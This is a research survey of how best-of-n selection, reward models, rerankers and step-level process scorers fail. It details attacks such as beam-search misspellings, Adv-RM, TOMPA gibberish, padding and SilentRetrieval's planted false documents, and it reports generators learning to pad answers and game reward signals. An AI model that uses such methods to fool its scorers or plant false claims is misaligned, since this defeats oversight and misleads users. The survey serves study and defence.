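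The table also puts random and systematic flaws on one scale, although they have different effects when a generator is trained against them. A generator trained against the scorer that checks whether the cited features are enough learned to pad its explanations, citing eight features in a case that three decided. Its score reached 0.940 while its true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Random misreading only weakened the training signal, and the seventh damaged scorer, an LLM judge, did no harm. These results come from reinforcement learning, which can make padding more common over time, whereas best-of-n can only pick padded explanations that the generator already produces.

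### Checks that only accept or reject

Many coding systems generate programs until one passes a set of tests, instead of ranking the candidates. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the tests let some wrong programs through. They accepted programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems, and then used much more thorough tests to find out which of the accepted programs were right.

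A formula from Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the result for a single task. Suppose that each program is correct with probability p, that correct programs always pass, and that wrong ones pass with probability f. The chance that a program passes is then s = p + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a correct program within n attempts is

(p/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

The second factor rises towards 1 as n grows, so extra attempts never make accuracy worse. Accuracy approaches a ceiling of p/s, the share of passing programs that are correct. If p is 0.2 and f is 0.05, the ceiling is 83%.

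The result changes if a wrong program does more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and tried different penalties for a wrong one. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even when computation wasn't counted. With higher penalties, making no attempts was sometimes best.

On any single task, the expected value would still move in only one direction as n grows, because every accepted program has the same chance of being correct. The downturn comes from averaging over tasks. The generator solves easy tasks in the first few attempts, so the programs accepted later come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of the passing programs are wrong.

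Weaker models had lower ceilings. For some of them, the ceiling was below what GPT-4o, a much stronger model at the time, achieved in one attempt, so no amount of sampling could have matched it. When a stronger generator writes a wrong program, though, the tests are less likely to catch it. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, although GPT-4o writes far fewer wrong programs.

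### Where quality keeps rising

Clear falls in quality are less common with learned scorers than the theory might suggest. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task (mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and code), with 32 answers per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code.

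For four of the six reward models, the drop in accuracy was statistically clear. Eurus-RM-7B did best at n = 2 and had lost 6 percentage points by n = 32. With the other three, picking one program at random gave higher accuracy than selecting with the reward model at any n above 1. The worst of them, InternLM2-7B, lost 17 points by n = 32. Another of the three, Nemotron-340B, has 340 billion parameters, so large reward models can also lower accuracy.

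Gui and colleagues also tried to predict which combinations would benefit from a smaller n. Measuring correctness among the top-scored answers on separate data worked very well, but ordinary ranking accuracy worked almost as well. In this data, the scorers that failed at the top were mostly poor at ranking in general. The spread of the scores, without information on which answers were correct, did not help.

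In a separate test on mathematics problems, accuracy showed no clear fall with up to 256 candidates for any of four reward models. It did fall when the researchers gave one of the models, Tulu, the answers without the questions. Accuracy then peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, and dropped 6 points from that peak by n = 256. The missing question may not be the cause, because accuracy showed no clear fall when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format. A developer could therefore cause over-optimisation by formatting the scorer's input incorrectly.

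*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* offers an explanation for why some falls appear early and others never appear in practice. Its researchers scored 10,000 answers to each problem with six highly ranked reward models. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but wrong answers often had more widely spread scores. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the highest score among the wrong answers catches up with the highest among the correct ones at roughly

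n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ is the mean score, σ is the standard deviation, and the subscripts stand for correct and wrong answers.

The value of n* depends strongly on the difference in spread. With a gap of 1 between the means, n* is about 7 when the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 when they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 when they differ by 0.2. At n = 100, one scorer can therefore be getting steadily worse while another with very similar statistics is still improving.

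The same scorer can also be reliable on one kind of task and unreliable on another. Iyengar examined selecting the answer with the highest combined score from many judges and reward models. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the selected answer was right 86% to 93% of the time in pools of 4 to 64 answers. On the science questions of GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than picking any answer that a single LLM judge accepted. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a similar limit within a single task, where selection works until n is large enough to include unusual answers that the scorer's training covered poorly.

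### What these errors offer an attacker

These measurements can help an attacker choose a target. They suggest that several reward models are weak on code, and that padding can get past scorers that don't penalise irrelevant material. Some errors are also common to many scorers. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight LLM judges. An attacker may not need to craft a wrong answer that wins, because an ordinary generator already produces convincing ones.

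The measurements are much less useful for judging how much damage an attacker could do. Without an attacker, best-of-n can only find errors that the generator produces. Even in Gao and colleagues' largest pools, which had 60,000 candidates, a flaw found in one answer in a million would turn up only 6% of the time. An attacker who can write a candidate directly can use that flaw every time, along with flaws that the generator would never produce.

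Using a gold reward model to judge quality also hides any errors it shares with the scorers. In the 2022 experiments, the small scorers had the same architecture as the gold model and were trained on its labels. If both overrate a text, the experiment counts it as a good answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be correlated in this way, and that their setup doesn't capture differences between the gold model's labels and what people want. An attacker would look for text that the scorer overrates, whether or not the gold model overrates it too.

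Gao and colleagues also set aside what they call adversarial Goodhart, in which the generator itself manipulates the scorer. They thought their models weren't capable of it and warned that the curves might break down for models that are.

A curve that never falls is therefore weak evidence of resistance to attack. An owner can use the 59 combinations in which the top scores held up to estimate what happens with 32 honest candidates, but not whether a thirty-third written by an attacker would score higher.

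## Text written to deceive reward models and rerankers

Researchers have tested many reward models and rerankers with text written to earn a higher score than it deserves, and they found text that succeeded against every one discussed here. However, most of the reward model studies compared the attacker's text with a single better answer instead of placing it in a pool of candidates.

### Small edits found by search

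The simplest attack takes a bad text and changes it a little at a time, keeping the changes that raise its score. Tamber and colleagues ran three versions. The crudest inserts, deletes or swaps characters and shuffles or repeats words. HotFlip, which needs the scorer's weights, replaces tokens (words or fragments of words). The third takes its replacements from a language model that predicts missing words, so each new word roughly fits its context.

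All three use a beam search that, at each step, makes 16 variants of each of 16 versions of the text and carries the best 16 forward. Up to eight of these may come from the previous step, so a round of bad edits does no harm. An attack fails if the text has not won after 512 steps.

The reward model was a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open language model. The researchers took 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. Each prompt had one good answer and three rejected ones. They kept only prompts on which all their models ranked the good answer highest, so every attack had to overturn a correct ranking. The reranker was a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, and it had 100 passages to rank.

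| Edits | Access needed | Success against the reward model (average steps) | Success against the reranker (average steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings and shuffled words | Scores | 93.3% (98) | 94.2% (122) |
| HotFlip token swaps | Weights | 95.3% (94) | 97.9% (62) |
| Plausible word swaps | Scores | 99.3% (49) | 93.8% (88) |

The averages count each failure as 512 steps. Access to the weights helped little. Against the reward model, plausible word swaps succeeded more often than HotFlip, which needs the weights, and took about half as many steps. Even so, 49 steps means about 12,000 score queries for one text.

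Larger reward models were not consistently harder to attack. The researchers also tested three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of strong reward models trained on 26 million preference pairs. Misspellings succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% against the 3-billion-parameter model and 84% against the 8-billion-parameter model. The 3-billion-parameter model has the same base model as the researchers' own reward model, against which misspellings succeeded 93% of the time. The Skywork model may have been harder to attack because it was trained on more data, but the two models' training may have differed in other ways too.

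Some of these successes may be partly deserved, because enough edits can change what a text means. In one published example, the attack tried to make an irrelevant passage about trees rank first for a question about caffeine. After 128 plausible word swaps, the passage ended with a description of coffee poisoning, which was related to the question but still didn't answer it. In another example, a rejected answer explained how to generate racist content, and the swaps added warnings against doing so. Such changes in meaning hardly explain the success of misspellings and HotFlip swaps, which turned most of the edited text into nonsense.

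#### Why the search budget matters

A weak search can make a scorer look much safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues showed this by attacking a retriever with misspellings in two searches of different sizes. The smaller search kept 8 versions, made 8 variants of each and stopped after 128 steps, using at most about 8,000 score queries. The larger search, described above, used up to 131,000.

| Retriever | Success of the smaller search | Success of the larger search |
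|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 99.7% |
| Extra training against misspellings | 9% | 78% |

A developer who ran only the smaller search would conclude that the extra training had nearly solved the problem. With the larger search, success rates against undefended scorers are all close to 100%, so they barely distinguish one scorer from another. The number of steps is then a more useful measure because it reflects how much work the attacker has to do.

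### Inserted words and sentences

An attacker may also want to slip a message, such as an advertisement, into a text that already scores well. To test this, Tamber and colleagues inserted unrelated sentences from Wikipedia and web pages into good texts. They placed the sentence unchanged at the start, middle or end in half of the tests, and had a language model work it into the text in the rest.

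The insertion raised the reward model's score in 2.3% of cases and the reranker's score in 21.1%. This difference doesn't prove that rerankers in general are more vulnerable, because the two scorers also differed in size, base model and training data. The researchers compared each altered text only with its own original, so the rates don't measure how often an altered text would score highest in a pool.

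A rate of 2.3% is less reassuring if the attacker can try many sentences. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 sentences would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one that raises the score. The true figure is probably lower, since some answers are likely to be much easier to attack than others.

An even simpler trick against rerankers is to insert the user's query into an irrelevant passage. This put the passage first 3.1% of the time, without any search or access to scores.

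Sentences written to raise a passage's rank work far better than random ones. Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026), in *Led to Mislead*, had a language model write sentences that relate to a query without answering it. Their attacker sees the order of the results but not the scores. The language model reads the five top-ranked passages and proposes sentences, which the attacker tries at different positions in the target passage. If none lifts the passage into the top ten, the model revises the best attempts, for up to five rounds.

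The researchers tested this on pools of 1,000 passages ranked by a small reranker. Of the passages that started between 51st and 100th place, 62% reached the top ten, as did 29% of those that started in the last five places. These rates are for the best sentence found for each passage after trying the alternatives on the target reranker itself. The inserted sentences read smoothly, and an automatic measure of acceptable English barely changed.

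Adding one word to a passage can raise its rank. In *One Word is Enough*, Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026) represent each word in a query as a vector, average the vectors and pick the word closest to the average. Adding this word at the start of a passage requires no access to the reranker, and it improved the passage's rank in 44% to 57% of cases across two rerankers and two sets of queries. When the researchers used the reranker's gradients to choose where to put the word, the success rate rose to about 90% for one reranker and 60% to 65% for the other.

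An attack counts as a success here if it raises a passage's rank at all within a list of 100, and attacks that used gradients gained only 8 to 13 places on average. Passages ranked between about 40th and 80th were the most vulnerable. A gain of that size could move them past the cut-off for a later stage of ranking, but not to first place.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

An attacker can also train a language model to write answers that the target overrates, using the target's score as the reward. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained model can then attack new prompts without a separate search for edits to each answer.

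Training on the target's score alone is a poor way to find bad answers, because many high-scoring answers really are good. When Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tried it, they mostly got decent answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Their own method, Adv-RM, adds a second reward model and looks for answers on which the two disagree. The attacking model's reward is

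s₁ − λs₂ if s₁ > T, and s₁ − C otherwise

where s₁ is the target's score and s₂ the second model's score, both on a standardised scale. T is the average score that the target gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant C ensures that an answer below this threshold always earns less than one above it. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so once an answer has passed the threshold, the attacker gains most by lowering the second model's score.

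Adv-RM needed both the threshold and the unequal weights. In a synthetic test, a large reward model's scores served as the measure of true quality. An attack succeeded if the target scored the answer above average while the large model scored it far below ordinary answers. Adv-RM succeeded 93% of the time on the training prompts, but only 16% with equal weights and never without the threshold. It also filters its answers, keeping those with high target scores and unusually strong disagreement. Without the filter, success fell to 73%.

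Disagreement between reward models is a useful guide to answer quality only when it is large. Among ordinary answers, disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.05). Among Adv-RM's answers, the correlation was −0.70, so those with more disagreement tended to be worse. However, Adv-RM can't find answers that both reward models overrate.

Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three reward models that were among the best available at the time. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer and a judge preferred the other one. The judges were four people, who assessed 50 pairs per method, and two language models, which had to make the same choice when the order of the answers was swapped.

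| Target | Success according to people | According to DeepSeek-R1 | According to Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Llama 405B recognised only 24% of the attacks on the Nemotron 70B model as successful, while people recognised 83%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also deceive language models acting as judges. If so, checking a reward model's choice with a language model would miss many mistakes.

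Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. The Nemotron 70B model did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model overrated answers without punctuation.

#### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Adv-RM starts from a model that writes fluent language, so its search tends to stay close to readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with an attack called TOMPA. A language model outputs a series of numbers, each standing for a token. TOMPA replaces every number according to a fixed table before turning the output into text, which produces gibberish, much like a sentence typed on a keyboard with rearranged keys.

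The reward model scores this gibberish, and the attacking model receives the score as its reward. Over time, the attacking model learns which of its own tokens turn into high-scoring text. The attack requires only the reward model's scores, not its weights or a second reward model.

The researchers tried two tables, one that randomly shuffles the vocabulary and one that maps each token in one model's vocabulary to the token with the same number in another's. Their main target was the largest of the three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which had ranked first on RewardBench 2. They generated eight texts for each of 100 prompts and compared each text with one answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.

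| Text | Average score | Share that outscored GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.5 | |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Another model's vocabulary, after training | +33.6 | 97.6% |
| Shuffled vocabulary, after training | +43.8 | 100% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 26-point lead implies odds of about 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

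The random tokens' low scores rule out the explanation that the reward model overrates any text unlike its training data. The low scores before training show that shuffling the vocabulary isn't enough by itself. The attack works because training finds particular patterns that the reward model overrates. These patterns are so rare that scoring random strings, as Kwa and colleagues did, is very unlikely to reveal them.

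It is less clear why these patterns work. Texts produced with another model's vocabulary scored above 30 on average at 2,048 tokens, but only about 7 when the researchers cut them to 1,792. The drop could be due to the shorter length or to the loss of something in the last 256 tokens, and this experiment can't separate the two. A length limit might therefore stop these particular texts, but an attacker could train again with shorter ones.

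The attack also worked on a Skywork reward model built on Qwen instead of Llama. The gibberish averaged 16.9 and 14.8 with the two tables, compared with 8.1 for GPT-5's answers. It outscored those answers at least 93% of the time. Random tokens again scored below zero.

An attacker could use TOMPA to replace a useful answer with rubbish, but not to make anyone believe a false claim. Readers would notice at once that something was wrong, but the problem might go undetected if an automated system passes the answer to another program.

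### Documents planted for a search system

An attacker who wants to spread a false claim needs a text that people and language models will accept. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) studies this problem in systems where a language model answers questions from documents found by a search. The attacker plants one document for each target question that asserts a false answer to it.

The attack starts from the passage that the retriever ranks first for the question. It changes up to three tokens at a time, using the retriever's weights to keep the passage close to the question, and rejects changes that make the text too improbable as English. A language model then adds a sentence with the false answer in the style of the passage. Without the earlier edits, this sentence would often make the passage rank much lower. The complete attack put the passage in the top ten for 84.6% of questions, compared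 with 38.2% when Qian added the sentence to an unedited passage.

A reranker with 22 million parameters removed some of the planted documents from the top ten. Qian then adapted the attack to this defence by adding the reranker's score to the attack's objective.

| Setting | Planted document in the top ten | Final answer endorses the false claim | Time per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 84.6% | 57.5% | 15 minutes |
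| Reranker, original attack | 73.2% | 46.8% | 15 minutes |
| Reranker, adapted attack | 79.4% | 51.2% | 42 minutes |

The adapted attack recovered more than half of the places the reranker had taken away. The attacker had an advantage, however, because the attack was optimised against the same family of rerankers that the defender used. Two larger rerankers reduced the original attack's rate further, to 68.9% and 68.4%, but Qian did not test an adapted attack on them.

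These tests do involve selection from a pool of 361,000 passages. But unlike in best-of-n, the attacker's passage doesn't have to rank first, because the system passes several passages to the language model.

Expanding the collection from 100,000 to 21 million passages with honest documents lowered the rate without a reranker surprisingly little, from 86.4% to 74.2%. This is probably because most of the added passages were unrelated to the question and so did not compete with the planted document. The earlier calculations for an inserted candidate assumed that every honest candidate was a serious rival, which is more realistic when a generator writes all of them for the same prompt.

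The planted documents were also hard for people to spot. Annotators flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary passages and 83.3% of documents from an older attack that ignored fluency. With 150 documents of each kind, the gap between planted and ordinary passages could be due to chance.

### What the attacks need and what they had to beat

| Attack | Access to the scorer | How the text reads | What it had to beat |
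|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings (Tamber and colleagues) | Scores | Mostly nonsense | One better answer, or a shortlist of 100 passages |
| HotFlip swaps | Weights | Mostly nonsense | The same |
| Plausible word swaps | Scores | Clumsy but partly readable | The same |
| Unrelated sentence | None | Readable | The same text without the sentence |
| Sentence related to the query (Bigdeli and colleagues) | Order of the results | Fluent | 1,000 passages |
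| One word from the query's topic (Karmakar and colleagues) | None, or weights | Almost unchanged | Its own earlier rank among 100 passages |
| Adv-RM (Bukharin and colleagues) | Scores, plus a second reward model | From repetition to partial gibberish | One ordinary answer |
| TOMPA (Zhang and colleagues) | Scores | Gibberish | One GPT-5 answer |
| SilentRetrieval (Qian) | Retriever's weights, plus the reranker's scores if adapted | Nearly as fluent as ordinary text | 361,000 passages |

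None of the attacks on reward models involved a pool of candidate answers. The edits by Tamber and colleagues would probably do worse in a pool, because they only had to outscore one good answer. Adv-RM would probably do worse too, because it only requires its answers to score above the target reward model's average for the prompt.

TOMPA's margin is much larger. With the shuffled vocabulary, even the lowest-scoring of the eight texts for each prompt averaged 42.8. Zhang and colleagues give scores for only two GPT-5 answers on this target, 28.8 and 30.6. A TOMPA text would therefore probably win most pools it was inserted into, though the researchers did not test this.

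### Do attacks transfer between scorers?

An attacker who can't query the target scorer has to develop the text against another scorer and hope that it works on both. There is little evidence that such attacks transfer between reward models. Adv-RM's attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to others, and its attacks on either of the two Nemotron models did not transfer to the other.

The design of Adv-RM partly explains this. It rewards answers that a second reward model scores badly, and when the target was the Nemotron 340B model, the second model was the Nemotron 70B. Adv-RM therefore trained attacks on the 340B model to fail against the 70B model. This doesn't explain why attacks on the 70B model failed against the 340B model, since they were trained with a different second model. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether TOMPA's gibberish transfers. The patterns TOMPA found differed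 between targets, which suggests that each one exploits quirks of a particular model.

Attacks on search systems seem to transfer better. Bigdeli and colleagues report that their attack works across several kinds of reranker, including one based on a large language model. Qian's attack optimised documents for one retriever, and those documents reached the top ten for 57% to 73% of questions with five others. Part of that success may come from the starting passages, which were already highly relevant to the questions. Qian doesn't report how well passages with the false sentence but no other edits would have done on those five retrievers.

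The difference between rerankers and reward models probably comes from what the scorers of each kind share. Every reranker has to reward a match between the query and the text, so adding words related to the query should raise a text's score with most of them. Reward models judge a looser mixture of qualities, and the errors found so far, such as overrating answers without punctuation, look more accidental.

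Transfer matters less if the owner uses a public reward model without changing it. The attacker can then download the same model, with its weights, and score as many texts as their computing resources allow. Limits on queries to the owner's system would not affect this search for a deceptive text, because the attacker would only need to submit the finished version.

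## Scorers that grade reasoning step by step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1, and the system has to combine these scores into one number before best-of-n can compare solutions. The combining rule matters to an attacker because it determines whether high scores on extra steps can make up for a low score on a wrong one.

### Four rules for combining step scores

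*VersaPRM* (2025) describes three common rules for scoring a whole solution, which use the lowest step score, the last step score or the mean. Many systems use a fourth, the product of all the step scores. The table applies the four rules to four invented solutions to the same problem, with each rule's winner in bold.

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
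| A | 0.60, 0.40, 0.70, 0.99 | **0.99** | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.98, 0.98, 0.46, 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.43 | **0.85** |
| C | 0.90, 0.90, 0.65, 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.65 | **0.47** | 0.84 |
| D | 0.75, 0.80, 0.75, 0.82 | 0.82 | **0.75** | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Each rule picks a different solution. If B's third step is a mistake that carries through to its answer, the mean picks a wrong answer because three good steps outweigh the bad one. The product is biased towards short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, the product is 0.81 for a four-step solution and 0.54 for a twelve-step one.

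Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built Alibaba's open scorer Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, explain in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the best rule for combining step scores depends on what the scorer learned to predict. If people or an LLM judge marked each training step as right or wrong, the score estimates whether that step is correct, and taking the minimum or the product makes sense. A cheaper way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from there several times and check how often the final answer is right. The score then estimates the chance of eventual success, and the last step's score already takes the earlier steps into account. In tests with eight solutions per problem, the last-step rule worked better for scorers trained this way, while the minimum and the product worked better for scorers trained on correctness judgments.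 *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had also found that the last-step rule did poorly with human step labels.

Papers still differ in how they turn step scores into a score for the whole solution. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score to choose among up to 128 solutions, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product of the step scores for some scorers and the minimum for others. Researchers have used the product, the minimum and the mean with the same Qwen model, so its results in different papers are not directly comparable.

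Selecting by step scores does not always beat a majority vote. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer averaged 67.6% across seven benchmarks, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote among the same eight solutions. The other open process reward models of about that size all did worse than the vote. Four of them, including one from the Chinese company Skywork, gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which means they were often grading the answer more than the reasoning.

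### Steering a search before a solution is finished

Step scores can also guide a solution while the generator is still writing it. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses beam search, in which the system scores N partial solutions and keeps the best w. The generator then extends each of those with several alternative next steps, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete. If the system discards nothing along the way, beam search is the same as ordinary best-of-n.

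Discarding partial solutions saves computation, but the search can't recover a good one it drops early. If each round has a 3% chance of eliminating every partial solution that could still reach the right answer, the search has a 46% chance of failing this way over 20 rounds. Joo and Klabjan prove that the risks accumulate like this when the search keeps only one path and the scorer's errors include normally distributed noise. Generating more candidates per round makes it more likely that at least one is on a correct path, but it also adds wrong ones that might score well by luck. Keeping more paths helps, because several wrong ones must then outscore every good one at once.

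*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that, on two sets of mathematics problems, guided search beat plain repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind as their number grew. Guided search also gives an attacker an earlier opportunity, because if the scorer overrates one step near the start, the search may discard the good solutions before the generator has finished them.

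### Padding, reordering and confident wording

Restating a step or adding the word "clearly" should not change the score a solution receives. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems, about half of which contained a deliberate mistake. They made three kinds of change that should not affect correctness: padding, which adds steps that restate earlier ones; reordering, which moves steps that don't depend on each other; and confidence markers, which are phrases such as "by definition".

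The researchers measured how much each change weakened the correlation between score and correctness, and counted how many solutions gained more than 10% in score. For each of the five process reward models, they averaged the step scores.

| Scorer | Original correlation | Loss from padding | Loss from reordering | Scores inflated by padding | Scores inflated by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
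| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Confidence markers had a much smaller effect, reducing the correlation by at most 0.020 and inflating between 3% and 14% of scores. RLHFlow looks robust mainly because its scores were only weakly related to correctness to begin with.

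Padding works on a mean by simple arithmetic. If a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, adding m steps with a mean score of u changes the overall mean by

m/(k + m) · (u − r)

provided that the original steps keep their scores. Four extra steps scoring 0.98 would raise solution B in the earlier example from 0.85 to 0.915, without correcting its mistake. For Math-Shepherd, the added steps scored slightly below average, so padding lowered the mean score by 0.027. The correlation still fell because the effect varied from one solution to another.

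These correlations don't directly measure how well best-of-n would work, because they pool solutions to different problems, whereas best-of-n compares solutions to the same problem. Shihab and colleagues also altered both right and wrong solutions, but an attacker would alter only their own. If padding raised every score by the same amount, the correlation would not change, yet a padded wrong solution could outscore an unpadded right one. The inflation rates are therefore more informative about an attack.

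Some of the effect of reordering may reflect real errors in the reordered solutions. Annotators who checked a sample of 500 altered solutions found that 11.3% of the reorderings were invalid. The researchers removed the invalid cases they identified, but others may remain among the unchecked solutions.

#### Why none of the three defences is enough

The researchers tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd. The first gets a second score from an LLM judge and flags an altered solution if the lower of the two scores is more than 10% above the original solution's score. The second abstains when a score looks unusual compared with those of 1,000 unaltered solutions. The third subtracts 0.02 points per step and flags any increase of more than 10%.

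| Defence | Padded solutions caught | Reordered solutions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second score from an LLM judge | 19% | 34% | 5% to 6% |
| Abstaining on unusual scores | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Penalty for each step | 13% | 22% | 4% to 5% |

The second score caught the most attacks, but it also caused the most false alarms and missed four fifths of the padded solutions. Shihab and colleagues say abstaining failed because the altered solutions' scores stayed within the normal range. It also could not have caught a score that was too high, because their formula checks for unusually low ones. The penalty for each step caught fewer padded solutions than reordered ones, although it should have been most useful against padding.

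The first and third defences have a more basic problem. They compare the altered solution with its original, but an attacker who inserts a candidate into the pool would submit only the altered version.

### Taking the minimum limits padding

The minimum should resist padding better than the mean, because steps added at the end of a solution can't raise its lowest step score. They can't raise the product of its step scores either. Under the last-step rule, an attacker needs only one final step that scores well.

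In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) compared the mean and the minimum on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scorer. They took correct solutions, changed the final answer to a wrong one and tried 45 edits per solution with each rule. An edit succeeded if the wrong version outscored the correct original.

| Problems | Rule | Successful edits | Largest rise in score |
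|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Mean | 44 | 0.294 |
| GSM8K | Minimum | 1 | Not given |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | Mean | 41 | 0.232 |
| MATH-500 | Minimum | 19 | 0.020 |

When the step scores were averaged, at least one edit succeeded on about 17% of the GSM8K problems. In a separate test, padding raised the score of wrong solutions even when it was only empty filler or restatements of the goal. Edits that only corrupted the reasoning never raised it.

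Using the minimum step score gave less protection on the harder problems, where 19 edits still succeeded, although the gains were tiny. An attacker can raise the minimum by rewriting or removing the lowest-scoring step. The minimum also gives no protection if the scorer gives the incorrect step a high score.

### Rewording a solution and corrupting its reasoning

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran three increasingly demanding tests on the Qwen scorer and two Skywork scorers. They used the lowest step score for Qwen, which checks for errors, and the last step's score for Skywork, which estimates the chance of success.

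The first test measured how scores from the two 7-billion-parameter scorers changed when GPT-4o reworded or corrupted a solution. The table gives the average change.

| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
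| Unfounded assumption in the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers ignored changes of wording, as they should. Skywork also largely ignored unfounded assumptions. Qwen usually lowered its scores sharply for them, but it left the scores of some corrupted solutions almost unchanged. Qwen's scores also barely changed when the question was missing, which is less clearly a mistake, since the individual steps may still be correct.

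The paper's results for unrelated questions are inconsistent. According to the main text, Skywork typically cut the score by about 0.8, while Qwen mostly left it high. But in the appendix averages shown above, Qwen made the larger cut, so it is unclear which scorer better detects that a solution answers the wrong question.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that these scorers detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning. That is too strong for Qwen, whose score fell by 0.85 when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. But Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found other evidence that formatting influences it. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, they examined features inside the Qwen scorer that appeared related to reasoning, and found that 80% responded to things like spacing and punctuation.

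### Optimised tokens

In the second test, the researchers used each scorer's gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school competition, then tried them on eight solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME.

| Scorer | 2024, no tokens | 2024, best result with tokens | 2025, no tokens | 2025, same tokens |
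|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.352 | 0.320 | 0.389 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The attack on the smallest scorer worked almost as well on new problems, so an attacker could prepare the tokens once and reuse them. The tokens were mostly ordinary mathematical connectives and formatting. The attack had little effect on the larger Skywork scorer and lowered Qwen's scores.

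Tiwari and colleagues suggest that using the minimum step score protected Qwen, because raising one step's score pushed others down. The experiment can't establish this, because Skywork-7B also held up fairly well with the last-step rule, and the two attacks were different. The researchers put the tokens after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen, since tokens at the end could not have raised a minimum. This resistance to tokens at the end is a real advantage of using the minimum.

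The Qwen result is also odd because the search was supposed to raise the scores of the eight solutions from 2024, but left them lower than they were with no tokens. This suggests that the search worked badly, and a stronger one might have succeeded. Tamber and colleagues' tests of a retriever showed how much safer a scorer can look when the search against it is weak.

### Generators trained on step scores

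The third test gave the optimiser much more freedom. Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on the 2024 AIME problems, using only the step scorer's output as the reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline figure of rewards above 0.9 therefore applies only to the Qwen run.

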